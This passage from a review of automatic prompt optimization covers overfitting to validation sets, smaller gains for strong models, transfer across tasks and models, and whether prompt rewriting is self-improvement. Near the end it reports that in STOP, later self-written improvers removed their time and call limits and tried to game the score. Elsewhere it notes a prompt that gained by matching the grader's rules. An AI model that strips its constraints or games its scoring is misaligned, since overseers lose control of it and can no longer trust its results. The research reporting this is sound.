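The tie is only approximate, because these are single runs and the budgets differ from task to task. On HoVer, the simple search scored only 45.7% with 620 rollouts, so Chen reports a much longer run instead. With the short run, its average would have been 59.6%. Conversely, a longer run on HotpotQA, with a budget similar to GEPA's, raised the simple search's score from 59.0% to 63.7%, close to GEPA's 65.0%. GEPA kept a clearer lead on LiveBench-Math. Its written feedback may help more on tasks with several steps of reasoning, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that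 of GEPA's way of choosing candidates.

Chen also tested StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Removing the training made almost no difference on classification tasks and cut the compute to about a third. Training raised scores by 2.3 points on a group of open-ended writing tasks and by 1.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It also raised scores by 4.4 points on simple language tasks, but the version without training caught up when it ran about three times as long.

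The same experiments show how misleading validation scores can be. On IFBench, the simple search's winning prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini scored 96.7% on the validation questions and 51.5% on the test set. Picking the best of about 20 prompts on 30 questions would inflate a true accuracy of 51.5% by roughly 17 points through luck. That is less than half the gap, so the validation questions must also have been easier. More searching sometimes hurt, as on LiveBench-Math, where tripling the budget raised the validation score but lowered the test score.

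### Does a stronger model gain less?

In 2023 and 2024, the concern was that weak models couldn't write good prompts. In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang and colleagues used the same model to write the instructions and to answer GSM8K questions:

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | "Let's think step by step" | OPRO's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2 7B | 24.3 | 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 32.1 |
| LLaMa-2 13B | 32.8 | 31.2 |
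| LLaMa-2 70B | 39.4 | 28.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3 | 76.9 |

Only the smallest LLaMa model and Gemini-Pro, the strongest of the group, did better with OPRO. The largest LLaMa model had the biggest drop, so size alone doesn't explain the results. OPRO gave the 7B and 70B models the same instruction, "The correlation is present", and the 7B improved while the 70B got worse. That instruction gives no useful guidance on maths problems, and OPRO probably chose it because the scores were noisy.

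By 2025 the concern had become that strong models no longer needed better prompts. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, tested EvoPrompt, ProTeGi and BPO (a small model trained to rewrite prompts) on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On two classification tasks, scores rose by an average of 0.9% of their starting value for DeepSeek and 1.2% for Gemini. On summarizing and simplifying text, they rose by 1.0% and 2.0%. For example, on SST-5, where the model judges how positive film reviews are, EvoPrompt raised DeepSeek's score from 56.0% to 56.6%, or three more correct answers out of 500.

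EvoPrompt's relative gain on SST-5 was 12% with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, 5.9% with the 72-billion version and 1.1% with DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues suggest that small models benefit from hints that larger ones don't need, such as a statement that the text is a news article. The trend is plausible, but DeepSeek belongs to a different family of models from Qwen. The evidence also covers only ordinary language tasks, on which the optimized prompts were mostly light rewordings. Zhou and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

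Yang and Li tested reasoning models and found no significant accuracy gain from any of four optimizers on qwen3.8-flash. On a financial-analysis task, GEPA raised the score by 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 190 GPQA questions, five versions of the prompt scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and GEPA tried 28 rounds of changes without accepting one. The model had already solved all 60 problems in a set from the AIME maths competition, which left no room for improvement.

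The GPQA result is the most informative of these, because many of the other comparisons used only 20 test questions. Yang and Li treat differences below 0.01 as noise, based on repeated tests of the same prompt on the same questions. Those tests don't measure how much the results would change with other questions, so a moderate gain could easily have gone unnoticed. The searches were also short, with budgets as low as eight.

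Yang and Li found an exception with a stronger model, gpt-6, whose financial-analysis score rose from 0.70 to 0.84 with GEPA. GEPA's prompt included some of the grader's rules, among them a required two-part template for the summary. When Yang and Li removed that section, the score fell by about 0.035, so about a quarter of the gain came from matching the grader. They attribute the rest to clearer instructions, such as the order of the calculations. This was one task with few test items, but it shows that a strong reasoning model can still gain when the original prompt leaves out something necessary.

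### Format or reasoning?

GEPA raised DeepSeek's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%, a gain large enough to remain after correction for selection noise. Giummarra and colleagues compared the individual answers to find out what had improved. Of the 250 test problems, 18 went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong.

In 12 of the 18 cases, the model had originally used up its limit of 4,096 tokens without giving a readable answer. GEPA's prompt told it to output only the final answer in the required box, and it then finished within the limit. In the other 6, the original answer was mathematically correct but in a form the grading program rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. None of the 18 showed the new prompt correcting a mistake in the reasoning, though the 12 unfinished answers left no reasoning to inspect.

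The new prompt is useful to anyone who needs a readable answer within a fixed token limit, and it also cut the average response time from 66 to 46 seconds. But the gain isn't evidence that DeepSeek became better at maths, and a higher token limit might have removed much of it.

The Qwen result is harder to interpret. GEPA raised Qwen's score from 82.8% to 90.4%, with 22 problems newly right and 3 newly wrong. One call timed out under each prompt, so the gain didn't come from fewer timeouts. Giummarra and colleagues did not publish the same check of individual answers for Qwen, so the gain could come from better reasoning, better formatting or both.

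In another recent experiment, better prompts did seem to make the model reason more. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance, then ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad three times each with Claude Haiku 4.5. The starting prompt asked for only a JSON object. Many of the optimized prompts led the model to reason in ordinary text first, even though most of them still contained that instruction.

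| HotpotQA, exact match (%) | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 200 output tokens | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| Limit of 1,024 output tokens | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |

The gains were large with output limits of both 200 and 1,024 tokens. At 200 tokens, many responses ended before the answer appeared, which hurt MIPROv2 most. At 1,024 tokens, MIPROv2 went from last place to first with the same prompts. The ranking of optimizers can therefore depend on the output limit, which is unrelated to how they search.

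Reasoning before answering probably doesn't explain the whole gain. With the higher limit, only about a quarter of the responses under TextGrad's prompts began with reasoning, but accuracy rose by almost 36 points. Exact match also favors answers worded like the reference, and the starting score of 19.3% is low for such a capable model, so some of the improvement may come from shorter or more conventional answers. Han and Kim did not test these explanations separately.

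Asking for reasoning doesn't always help. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) compares prompt edits that added step-by-step reasoning with edits that didn't. Adding it was associated with a gain of 8.8 points on a coin-flip tracking task and a loss of 16.2 points on MultiArith's maths problems. These are simple comparisons, so other differences between the edits may explain part of the effect. But they fit the pattern in the audits, where the same kind of advice helps on some tasks and not on others.

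### When the prompt leaves something out

Defenders of prompt optimization can reply that many of the null results come from tasks where the plain prompt already told the model all it needed. Gains appear when a prompt lacks rules that the model could follow if it knew them. Giummarra and colleagues express the available room as

$$H=s_{\text{max}}-s_{\text{base}}$$

where $s_{\text{base}}$ is the score with the plain prompt and $s_{\text{max}}$ is the best score that any prompt could achieve with the same model and grading rule. No optimizer can truly gain more than $H$, which they call headroom. Nobody can measure $s_{\text{max}}$ directly, but repeated failures to improve suggest that $H$ is small.

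The evidence fits this reply fairly well. The model could produce the JSON format in HelpSteer2 and follow the calculation order in the financial task once the prompt spelled them out. Han and Kim found a similar contrast. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, exact match rose from 35% to between 72% and 78%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions, the starting prompt already scored 90.8% and no optimizer made a noticeable difference.

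By contrast, a prompt can't easily supply knowledge the model lacks or make room for a longer answer. Yang and Li tested six prompting methods on very hard expert questions, and each got only 2 or 3 of 30 right. GEPA added advice about chemistry and physics to its prompt, but this didn't help. When Yang and Li limited the output to 150 tokens, every method failed because the model ran out of room.

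The reply also explains why results for the same benchmark differ so much. GEPA's original 31-point gain on HotpotQA started from a prompt that didn't explain the program's Wikipedia search. Giummarra and colleagues instead gave the models a one-line instruction and the relevant paragraphs, along with some irrelevant ones. GEPA found nothing better for Qwen and returned the starting prompt, while its new prompt for DeepSeek was no improvement.

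A person could try to write the missing rules by hand, but the hand-written prompts in that study had mixed results. On HotpotQA, they scored about 2 points below the one-line instruction with both models. On MATH-500, they scored 87.2% with DeepSeek and 86.8% with Qwen, each 3.6 points below GEPA. The optimizer found formatting rules that the person had missed, although the person might also have found them by reading the grading program more carefully.

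The gains of the research agent and of ReASearch on command-line work suggest that longer tasks may leave more to explain in a prompt. Neither Chen nor Giummarra and colleagues tested long tasks that require tools, so their audits can't show how much of such gains a simpler method would match.

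## How far do optimized prompts carry over to new questions, tasks and models?

An optimizer searches for a prompt using one set of questions from one task and one model. People who use the resulting prompt will have new questions, perhaps a related task, and eventually a newer model, and any of these changes can reduce the gain from optimization.

### New questions from the same task

Yang and colleagues found that OPRO's training accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard was often 5 to 20 points higher than its test accuracy. The difference was much smaller on GSM8K, where the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." scored 80.2% on both the training and test sets. OPRO used about five times as many training questions for GSM8K as for each BIG-Bench Hard task, so a prompt was less likely to score well in training by luck or by giving advice that suited only those questions.

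A training score that is too high can still show which prompt is better. Let $q(p)$ be a prompt's accuracy on new questions and $b(p)$ the amount by which its training score exceeds that. The training score is then

$$\hat q(p)=q(p)+b(p)$$

If two prompts have the same excess $b$, it cancels out when we compare their scores. This roughly happened with the sentences about sport. The training score was 4 points too high for the best of the fifty one-step instructions and 3.5 points too high for the instruction from OPRO's fourth step, so OPRO's instruction led by about the same margin on both sets.

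To check this more widely, Yang and colleagues divided the examples for two experiments into equal training, validation and test sets. They measured validation accuracy every three steps and found that it rose and fell with training accuracy, so OPRO normally uses no validation set and keeps the prompt with the highest training score. But the curves are averages over three runs. They show that the search made progress, but they are weaker evidence that the top prompt was better than those that scored almost as well, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. To reduce overfitting, Yang and colleagues suggest using more training questions and stopping earlier.

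Overfitting may also depend on whether the optimizer writes instructions or chooses demonstrations, and in 2024 the evidence favored demonstrations. In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the two on more than 20 tasks with PaLM 2, and also tested early Gemini models. They allowed each instruction optimizer, including APE, ProTeGi and OPRO, 32 prompt evaluations, and bootstrapped the demonstrations, as DSPy does. On held-out questions, "Let's think step by step." with well-chosen demonstrations beat optimized instructions with random demonstrations, and optimizing both worked best.

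Agrawal and colleagues found that this had changed by the time of GEPA. They repeated a measurement that Wan and colleagues had proposed, the generalization gap:

$$\text{gap}=s_{\text{validation}}-s_{\text{test}}$$

The gap was smaller for GEPA's instructions than for MIPROv2's prompts, which also contain demonstrations. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to GEPA's design and to newer models being better at following instructions. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter.

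GEPA and MIPROv2 search in different ways, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that demonstrations were the problem. Comparing MIPROv2 with and without demonstrations is a cleaner test. With GPT-4.1 Mini, adding them raised test accuracy on HotPotQA from 38% to 58%, but lowered it on PUPA from 91.9% to 83.4% and on both IFBench and HoVer by about 3 points. Scores on the two maths benchmarks rose slightly. Demonstrations raised the average by 1.5 points, but without HotPotQA it would have fallen.

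New questions may also be harder than the ones used to optimize the prompt. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimizers on eight models. It used 1,118 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, half for training and half for testing, and a model had to find every move to solve a puzzle. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 26.3% to 33.9%, while four of the eight models had no significant gain. In the three models examined closely, most of the improvement came on puzzles rated below 2,200 in difficulty, so someone with harder puzzles would see little of the average gain.

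### Related tasks

Yang and colleagues also took instructions that OPRO had found on GSM8K and tested them, unchanged, on MultiArith's arithmetic problems and AQuA's multiple-choice algebra:

| Accuracy (%) | PaLM 2-L, MultiArith | PaLM 2-L, AQuA | text-bison, MultiArith | text-bison, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 69.3 | 37.8 | 82.2 | 33.5 |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 87.5 | 44.1 | 85.5 | 29.9 |
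| "Let's think step by step." | 85.7 | 44.9 | 92.5 | 31.9 |
| APE's longer sentence | 72.8 | 48.4 | 93.7 | 32.3 |
| OPRO's instruction from GSM8K | 95.3 | 54.3 | 96.8 | 37.8 |

With PaLM 2-L, "Take a deep breath" beat "Let's think step by step." by more than 9 points on both MultiArith and AQuA. It beat the best of the other instructions by 7.8 points on MultiArith and 5.9 on AQuA. The 5.9-point lead could be luck, because AQuA has only 254 questions.

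Oddly, OPRO's instruction for text-bison only tied with "Let's think step by step." on GSM8K, but was 4.3 and 5.9 points ahead on MultiArith and AQuA, which it had not been tuned for. The instruction begins "Let's work together to solve math word problems!" and describes a general way of working, so little in it applied only to GSM8K. MultiArith and AQuA are similar to GSM8K, and these results don't show that such instructions help outside maths.

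Prompts optimized on chess puzzles produced no clear gain in actual play. Lesort and colleagues had three models play up to ten moves against Stockfish, a strong chess program, from ten starting positions. They measured each move's regret, meaning how much lower Stockfish rated the move than its own best move. Flash Lite's average regret fell from 56.0 hundredths of a pawn with the plain prompt to 52.7 with its best puzzle prompt. The other two models also improved slightly, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

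There were some hints of better play. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost by checkmate in 6 of 30 games instead of 9, and Qwen3.8 27B in 9 instead of 14, though differences this large could easily be chance. The puzzles may have been too narrow a training task, because a puzzle has a winning move to find, while much of a game consists of balanced positions with no such move.

### Which edits help on which tasks

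Prompts may transfer badly because an edit that helps on one task can hurt on another. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* looks for this pattern in the logs of optimization runs. Its main analysis covers 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts produced by DSPy's MIPROv2 on 11 benchmarks in five groups. GPT-4o scored the prompts on 12 features, such as how much irrelevant material they contained, and a program searched the added text for stock phrases.

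Simple averages would be misleading because optimizers make different edits in different situations. They might, for instance, add reminders mostly to long prompts. The analysis corrects for this by weighting the pairs. Let $T=1$ if an edit added a given feature and $T=0$ if it didn't. Let $e(X)$ be the estimated probability of adding the feature, given facts $X$ about the situation before the edit, such as the prompt's length, the model and the dataset. Each pair then has the weight

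$$w=\frac{\Pr(T=1)}{e(X)}\ \text{ if } T=1,\qquad w=\frac{\Pr(T=0)}{1-e(X)}\ \text{ if } T=0$$

An edit counts for more if it was unlikely in its situation. For example, if half of all edits add a reminder but only a quarter of edits to short prompts do, each reminder added to a short prompt counts double. The final figure is the weighted average change in accuracy for edits that added the feature, minus the same average for edits that didn't.

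Of 75 such comparisons, four remained significant after correction for the number of tests:

| Edit | Group of tasks | Difference (points) | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant material | Sequential | −6.0 | One, on the last letters of words |
| More advice to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 | The same one |
| Reminders such as "make sure to" | Maths | −10.3 | Mostly MultiArith |
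| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 | Boolean expressions and coin flips |

The logic result is the most convincing because it appears in both datasets and has a plausible explanation, which is that a model told to be brief may skip its working. The maths result is much less consistent between datasets. Before weighting, the difference was −27.7 points on MultiArith but only −1.9 on GSM8K, where just 14 edits added a reminder. The paper's own check, which used word count as a stand-in for irrelevant material, doesn't support its finding about such material. On the same last-letters task, edits that lengthened the prompt did 9.7 points better than the others. This is the opposite of the effect found for irrelevant material, though longer text isn't always redundant.

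This kind of study can show which edits tended to come before gains and losses with these optimizers and models, but not whether the edits caused them. An optimizer may add reminders because a prompt is already doing badly, and the weights correct only for differences that the researchers measured. Optimizers also tend to change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

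In the same paper's logs, adding phrases about step-by-step reasoning was associated with a loss of 4.8 points on maths, though this was not significant. But when the researchers added a structured step-by-step instruction in a small experiment, a small Qwen model's score on 25 GSM8K questions rose from 28% to 60%. The instruction also specified how to mark the final answer, so some of the gain may come from formatting. The researchers also used the associations to predict whether optimization would succeed on a group of tasks left out of the analysis, and the predictions were worse than chance. The associations are useful for choosing what to test, but they are not yet a reliable way to predict which prompts will transfer.

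### Other models

Agrawal and colleagues report one of the more successful transfers between models. They optimized prompts with GEPA on Qwen3 8B and then ran them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company:

| GPT-4.1 Mini (%) | Not optimized | GEPA prompts from Qwen3 8B | GEPA prompts from GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 38.0 | 65.7 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
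| HoVer | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.3 | 52.7 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |

The transferred prompts gained 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the 12.2 that GEPA gained by optimizing prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Half of the transferred gain came from HotPotQA, where the starting prompt didn't explain how the program's search worked. Adding that explanation would help almost any model. Much less carried over on the two maths benchmarks, where the transferred prompts gained an average of 2.2 points and the prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini gained 8.0.

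*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) finds smaller benefits. It turns models' reasoning into written advice and tests each of four models with its own advice and with advice from the other three. Scores rose by an average of 3.5 points with a model's own prompt and 1.3 with another model's. Prompts for predicting which error a program would raise transferred well, with gains of 6.0 points for a model's own prompt and 4.4 for another model's. On predicting a program's input, a model's own prompt raised scores by 3.5 points, but another model's lowered them by 0.7.

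*No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports a similar pattern for prompts optimized on DeepSeek-V3 and moved to Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. They usually still helped, but less than on DeepSeek, and in a few cases they did worse than the starting prompt. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), system prompts tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy by an average of 1.4% on a task of judging whether one statement follows from another. The transferred prompts left about 90% of the models' answers to the 400 questions unchanged.

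*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) reports a more favorable result on questions about images. Prompts tuned on three other models beat a TextGrad prompt tuned on the target model, Qwen3.5-4B, by 1.2 to 2.8 points. But the transferred prompts came from a different optimizer, so part of that lead may be due to a better optimizer. When that same optimizer tuned a prompt on Qwen3.5-4B itself, the prompt scored 75.0%, about 2 to 3.5 points above the transferred ones.

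The chess study has the widest range of models. Lesort and colleagues used eight models, took the best prompt from each of seven, and tried it on the other seven models, making 49 pairs. Average accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Flash Lite's prompt produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered average accuracy on five of the other seven.

The optimized prompt from Jev 1.13 improved the scores of all seven models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Jev solved only 7.3% of the puzzles with the plain prompt, but its optimized prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%. That was higher than any optimizer's average when searching on DeepSeek directly. A weak model can therefore produce a useful prompt for a stronger one, as Qwen3 8B did for GPT-4.1 Mini.

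The difference between these two prompts may come from what each search rewarded. Jev picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, so a prompt could raise its score only by helping it choose better moves, not by fixing the format of its answers. Flash Lite gained most from optimizers that can add puzzles it has solved as demonstrations, and those demonstrations may have suited it better than other models. Lesort and colleagues did not test either explanation.

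### Moving a prompt to a new model

Companies face this problem whenever they replace the model behind a working system. Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, describe how Amazon handles it for prompts that extract product details, such as a laptop's screen size, from catalogue entries. They divide a prompt into parts:

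| Part of the prompt | Example | On the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | What each product detail means and how to label it | Keep word for word |
| Output structure | The JSON format and what to write when a detail is missing | Adapt |
| Interface | The layout of messages and the role given to the model | Adapt |

Software reads a description of the new model and proposes versions of the two parts that need adapting. It rejects any version that produces invalid output and scores the others by

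$$U=J-\lambda R$$

where $J$ is accuracy on sample products, $R$ is a penalty for rule violations and unstable answers, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty. Most searches settled within 8 to 13 trials.

The results below are F1 scores for the prompts that used only text:

| F1 (%) | Old prompt reused | Prompt adapted by software |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 75.1 | 76.5 |
| Nova Pro | 74.8 | 76.3 |
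| Nova Premier | 77.5 | 77.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.7 | 78.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.9 | 77.5 |

Adapting the prompt raised scores by 0.5 to 1.5 points, with the larger gains on the two weaker Nova models. On Nova Lite, the adapted prompt found more of the product details but made slightly more mistakes, and it scored about the same as one that experts had rewritten by hand. Venkataraman and colleagues put the human work at 2 days per model, compared with about 60 days by hand. They give the same 60 days for all five models they list, so it is probably a rough estimate. On the two Claude models, the adapted prompt cost about three times as much to run per product as the old one.

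Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a prompt transfers reliably, while its structure and interface need to be adapted. Reusing the old prompt caused small losses, which fits the claim about meaning. But their software always left the meaning unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing it as well would have helped. The task, extracting product details, also has explicit rules, which probably transfer more easily than advice on how to reason.

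A reused prompt can score lower after a model upgrade. The same prompt scored 0.8 points lower on Claude 4 Sonnet than on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even after adaptation, it scored slightly lower on Claude 4 Sonnet than the unadapted prompt had on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A gain measured on one version of a model therefore has to be measured again on the next. Keeping the test questions and scoring rule makes it possible to compare the old optimized prompt with a plain one on the new model before running another search. Sometimes the plain prompt is better. With GPT-5.6 Luna, none of the six optimizers in the chess study improved on the plain prompt's average of 31.7%, and bootstrapped demonstrations lowered it to 23.2%.

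## Does prompt rewriting count as self-improvement?

Fernando and colleagues describe Promptbreeder as "self-referential self-improvement". In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) present a program that uses a language model to rewrite the program's own code, but they say this is "not full recursive self-improvement" because the model stays the same. Promptbreeder also leaves its model's weights unchanged, so the two groups disagree mainly about what the term requires.

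### Four claims

Calling a system self-improving can mean any of four things, each harder to show than the one before:

1. Self-made gains: the system does better because of changes it wrote.
2. Lasting self-change: the changes apply to the system itself and stay in place for later work.
3. A better improver: the system gets better at making such changes.
4. Compounding: each gain in that ability helps to produce the next one.

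To show that a system has improved its own performance, researchers need it to score higher on new questions than it does with its original prompt, over enough questions and runs to rule out luck. On some tasks, OPRO, DSPy, GEPA and Promptbreeder have all produced gains too large to be luck, though other tests found no gain.

A system makes a lasting change to itself only if it alters something it keeps using. Tao and colleagues point out that some early methods, such as Self-Refine, change only the model's output. In Self-Refine, a model criticizes and revises its own answer, but it starts the next question with the same instructions. An optimized prompt stays in place, but it changes the system that wrote it only if the same model writes and uses the prompt, or if we count the model that writes it and the model that uses it as one system.

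Evidence of a better improver comes from having early and late mutation prompts rewrite the same task prompts.

Compounding is harder still to establish. Suppose the first round of self-revision raises an improver's success rate by $g$, and each later round gains $r$ times as much as the round before. If $r$ is less than 1, the total gain approaches

$$g+gr+gr^2+\dots=\frac{g}{1-r}$$

If the first round gains $g=8$ points and each later round gains $r=0.5$ times as much as the one before, the total is 16 points, and the first five rounds supply 15.5 of them. If $r$ is 1 or more, the gains don't shrink until something else limits them. A gain in the second round is therefore weak evidence of how far the process will go. Researchers would need to measure several rounds, and run the original improver on the same work to check that the improved version caused the later gains.

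### Prompts as programs

The argument for calling prompt rewriting self-improvement assumes that a prompt is a language model's program and that the model rewrites its own prompt. If both are true, the model reprograms itself, and if its scores then rise, it has improved itself.

This argument adapts a much older idea. Zelikman and colleagues trace recursive self-improvement to work by I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky in 1966. In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote that the "program of a neural network is its weight matrix", the table of all its weights. Three years later he described a network that could change its own weights, including those that controlled how it made the changes. His Gödel machine, from 2003, is a design for a problem solver that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement.

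Fernando and colleagues applied the idea to text instead of weights. A network that sets its own weights needs extra parameters to control all the others, and a large model would need many of them. A prompt is short but strongly affects what the model does, so they treated the prompt as the program, following Zhou and colleagues.

An appendix to the Promptbreeder paper lists the ways the model's earlier output can influence its later behaviour, such as turning worked answers into new task prompts. Fernando and colleagues consider a system more self-referential the more of these it has. They also warn that an uncontrolled loop of this kind can drift away from the task or get stuck.

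A Gödel machine changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Promptbreeder judges a task prompt by a noisy score, without such a proof, so the changes it accepts aren't necessarily improvements.

The premise that a prompt is a program is also partly a metaphor. A computer carries out each line of a program as written, but a language model can ignore or misread its prompt. Promptbreeder's CommonsenseQA prompt, for example, worked well even though it described the questions incorrectly. The argument depends only on the prompt affecting what the model does, and changing the prompt often changes that a lot.

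Whether prompt rewriting counts as self-improvement depends on what we mean by "the model". The weights don't change, but the whole system of weights, prompts and code has rewritten part of itself, much as a computer with new software can do new things with the same processor. Treating that system as the model seems reasonable, because people never use the weights alone. But this supports only the claims that the system produced its own gains and made lasting changes to itself, because it can write a better task prompt without getting any better at writing prompts.

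### Can a prompt add new abilities?

If the weights stay frozen, a new prompt may only bring out abilities the model already gained in training. Fernando and colleagues partly agree, since their appendix describes Promptbreeder as "a mechanism to extract this knowledge" from the model.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, give a mathematical reason to expect a limit on what prompts can do. They studied prefix-tuning, which puts trainable numbers in front of the input at every layer of a model. Every text prompt has an equivalent prefix, so a prefix can do anything a prompt can.

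Their argument is about attention, the calculation that determines how much each word draws on the others. If $z_{ij}$ measures how relevant word $j$ is to word $i$, the share of attention that $i$ gives to $j$ is

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{z_{ir}}}$$

A prefix adds terms to the sum in the denominator, which shrinks the shares of all the other words by the same factor. Suppose 60% of the attention from "apples" goes to "three" and 20% to "red". If the prefix takes half of the attention, those shares fall to 30% and 10%, but "three" still gets three times as much as "red". The prefix can push the result in some direction, but it can't change the relative importance of the words in the question. Fine-tuning can, because it changes how the model calculates $z_{ij}$.

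Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompting can bring out skills a model learned in training and combine them to solve some similar new tasks, but can't teach it a task that needs new attention patterns. Fine-tuning the same number of parameters could be enough to learn such a task, so the number of adjustable parameters wasn't the obstacle.

This argument is exact only within a single layer. Each layer's output becomes the next layer's input, so a prompt can still change the relevance scores in later layers. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed the attention patterns of large models considerably, and that longer prefixes changed them more, but that the prefixes still performed badly. Prefixes may therefore be limited for some reason other than attention.

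*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in principle, frozen weights need not limit what a model can compute. It describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can compute anything a computer can if it receives the right prompt. The prompt encodes simple instructions, such as move one place left, write a 1, or jump to another line if the current symbol is 0. The model carries out these instructions one at a time and records its steps in its output. It can't have memorized the answers, because it has a finite size and there are infinitely many computable functions.

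For this transformer, the prompt really is a program. But Qiu and colleagues chose the weights to make that possible and assumed exact arithmetic, so their proof doesn't show that training on ordinary text produces a model this flexible.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more negative result about prompts whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the answers' length. For some sets of questions, every transformer of the kind studied has a set of answers that no such prompt can make it produce with low error. The proof uses two questions for which the transformer's outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer.

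Yu and colleagues see no contradiction with Qiu and colleagues' earlier proof, because that proof concerns a specially constructed transformer. The form of attention probably explains much of the difference. In Qiu and colleagues' design, attention can focus on a single word however long the text is. In Yu and colleagues' analysis, attention spreads out over a long prompt, so the question loses influence.

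What a prompt can do for a real model therefore depends largely on its training. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, tested this in a case simple enough to calculate. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, with a different random bias for each sequence. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the ideal prediction for the next flip is

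$$\Pr(\text{heads})=\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

A text prompt here is a made-up sequence of coin flips. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a prompt with 3 heads and 15 tails gives the correct prediction, 4/20. A longer prompt with about 20% heads makes the prediction more stable.

Prompting worked less well when the coin was equally likely to be one that lands heads 20% of the time or one that lands heads 80% of the time. An ideal predictor would start at 50% and move quickly towards 20% or 80% as the flips showed which coin it was. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails also makes the network start at 50%, but the network then predicts as if the coin were fair and adjusts too slowly. Changing the network's weights could solve the problem.

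So a prompt can pick out a task that training covered, but may fail on a new task or even a new mixture of familiar ones. This is hard to apply to the largest models. As Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows exactly what tasks their training covered, and these models can already carry out complex procedures, so it isn't clear what would count as a substantially new task.

Rewriting prompts can also match changing the weights. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, GEPA's prompts produced higher average scores than training with GRPO, though GEPA received more detailed feedback on some tasks. This suggests that rewriting prompts can produce some gains with fewer resources, but not that it can do everything training can.

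Frozen weights don't rule out a system producing its own gains or making lasting changes to itself, since using an existing ability better still improves performance. They are more of an obstacle to compounding, because with fixed weights and a fixed test, there is a highest score that any prompt can reach. The gains must therefore eventually stop, however good the system becomes at writing prompts.

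### A scoring rule from outside

Promptbreeder's scoring rule also comes from people. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that it invents new ways to change prompts but "does not invent new (auxiliary) ways of evaluating them". They call this a critical way in which Promptbreeder, unlike human thought, is not self-referential.

Disqualifying a system only because its scoring rule comes from outside would be too strict. A student who finds a better way to study has improved herself, even though other people set and mark her exam. An outside standard also makes improvement easier to check, because a system that could rewrite its own scoring rule could raise its score just by making the test easier.

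Zelikman and colleagues ran into a similar problem with STOP. They first stated the limits on time and function calls in the initial improver's prompt, which the system could edit. Later versions removed the limits and tried to game the score, so the researchers moved the limits into the description of the scoring function.

But unlike a student, Promptbreeder can't notice that it keeps confusing two formulas and set itself exercises on them, or decide that the exam isn't worth taking. It even learned from false algebra that happened to end in the right answer letter. A system that could invent its own checks might have started testing the algebra too.

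*Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets part of the standard change. It has one population of programs that work on a maths problem and another of optimizers, which in the experiments are prompts for improving programs. Several optimizers each try to improve the same programs, and the one whose new program scores highest wins. The system turns the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players.

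An optimizer has to improve to keep its rating as its rivals get better. Every contest still depends on a scoring function that people wrote, so the system can change how it ranks optimizers but not what counts as a good solution.

An outside scoring rule is therefore compatible with all four claims, but it limits what a system can get better at.

### A fixed instruction at the top

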